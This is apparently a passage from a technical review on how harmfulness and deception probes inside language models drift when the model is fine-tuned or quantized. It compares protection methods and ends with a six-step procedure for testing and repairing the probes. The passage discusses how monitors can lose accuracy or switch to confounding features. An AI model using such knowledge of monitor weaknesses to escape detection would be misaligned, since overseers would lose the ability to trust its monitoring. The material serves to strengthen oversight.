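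One version stores no earlier data and mainly protects features that the new task does not use. Refusal training uses harmfulness features, so this version would encourage them to move and give a harmfulness probe little protection when it most needs it. The "replay" version stores activations for 200 training sequences from each earlier task and protects every feature on those sequences, so it suits a monitor better.

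Ning and colleagues trained Gemma-2 9B on eight tasks in sequence and then on ten biomedical ones. "Learning" is the average score immediately after each task, and "retention" is the share of that score left at the end.

| Method | Learning, eight tasks | Retention | Learning, biomedical | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.564 | 69% | 0.667 | 75% |
| No stored data | 0.580 | 93% | 0.635 | 81% |
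| Replay | 0.570 | 97% | 0.662 | 93% |

The only clear reduction in learning was 0.032, on the biomedical tasks, for the version without stored data. Replay made each training step about a third slower and needed 1.4 GB of storage per task. Penalizing changes to important weights instead reduced learning much more, to 0.412 when the penalty was strong enough to retain 99% on the eight tasks. These scores measure the model's own answers, and Ning and colleagues did not test whether frozen probes stayed accurate.

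A simpler penalty may provide most of the protection. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which matches images with text. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the original autoencoder features were still in use, and the autoencoder reconstructed the activations so badly that outputting zero would have been better. Penalizing the squared movement of each activation raised the overlap to 67%, and penalizing the appearance of new features raised it to 78%. Accuracy on the new task was 82.8% and 82.9%, compared with 81.3% without a penalty, so neither penalty reduced it. But the feature penalty allows existing features to become stronger or weaker, which could still move a probe's scores across its threshold.

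Sparse concept anchoring assigns a concept its direction before the model has learned it. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes tests on a small network that compresses colors into four or five numbers. A penalty pulled labelled examples of red toward the first axis, with only about 83 labels among 96,064 training samples. Removing that direction from the activations disrupted red and left unrelated colors intact. But zeroing the weights for that axis also damaged cyan, because the network had used the axis for other colors too. Adding a penalty that first cleared the axis of all colors solved this.

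A probe for such a concept would have a known direction from the start, and clearing other features from that axis should reduce leakage. The method needed long training even for this simple network, and its developers have not yet tried it on transformers. They also did not test whether the direction persists when the model is later fine-tuned without the penalty.

### Retraining with labels

Retraining a probe takes a lot of work mainly when it requires new labels. If the probe detects harmful prompts, the old labels remain valid because they describe the prompts, so the developer only has to run the stored prompts through the new model. If the probe detects deception in the model's own replies, the new model may reply differently, so someone has to collect and label new replies.

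A developer who retrains a probe during fine-tuning can either continue from its current weights or start from scratch after each model update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses both methods. A retrained probe can switch to another feature without losing accuracy, so the new training set should include cases in which the intended feature and its likely confounders disagree. These cases take extra work to collect, but they can also correct a probe that never tracked the intended feature, which realignment cannot do.

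### A test procedure

The following procedure combines these checks. The studies above support individual steps but have not tested the whole sequence.

1. **Measure the noise floor.** On the original model, train ten probes on different samples of the labelled examples. Record how much their AUC, response and leakage vary. Set a threshold for each probe on one sample of harmless prompts from current traffic, and keep a second sample to test it.
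2. **Apply small changes.** Test the frozen probes with typos and rewording, after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, and after light fine-tuning on both unrelated and related data. Use several sizes of each change, and include the planned update itself.
3. **Test response and leakage.** For a harmfulness probe, use pairs of prompts in which only the intent differs, and pairs in which only the vocabulary, format or length differs. Have people confirm that the intended difference is the only one that matters.
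4. **Check the threshold.** Measure the false-positive rate on the second sample of harmless prompts and the detection rate on labelled harmful ones. Investigate if the false-positive rate has doubled or halved, even if the AUC is unchanged.
5. **Choose the cheapest repair that fits the failure.** If only the threshold is wrong, reset it. If the AUC has fallen by more than the noise floor, try realignment first. If the response is low or the leakage high, retrain with examples that separate the intended feature from the confounder.
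6. **Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the repaired probe**, using prompts that played no part in the repair.
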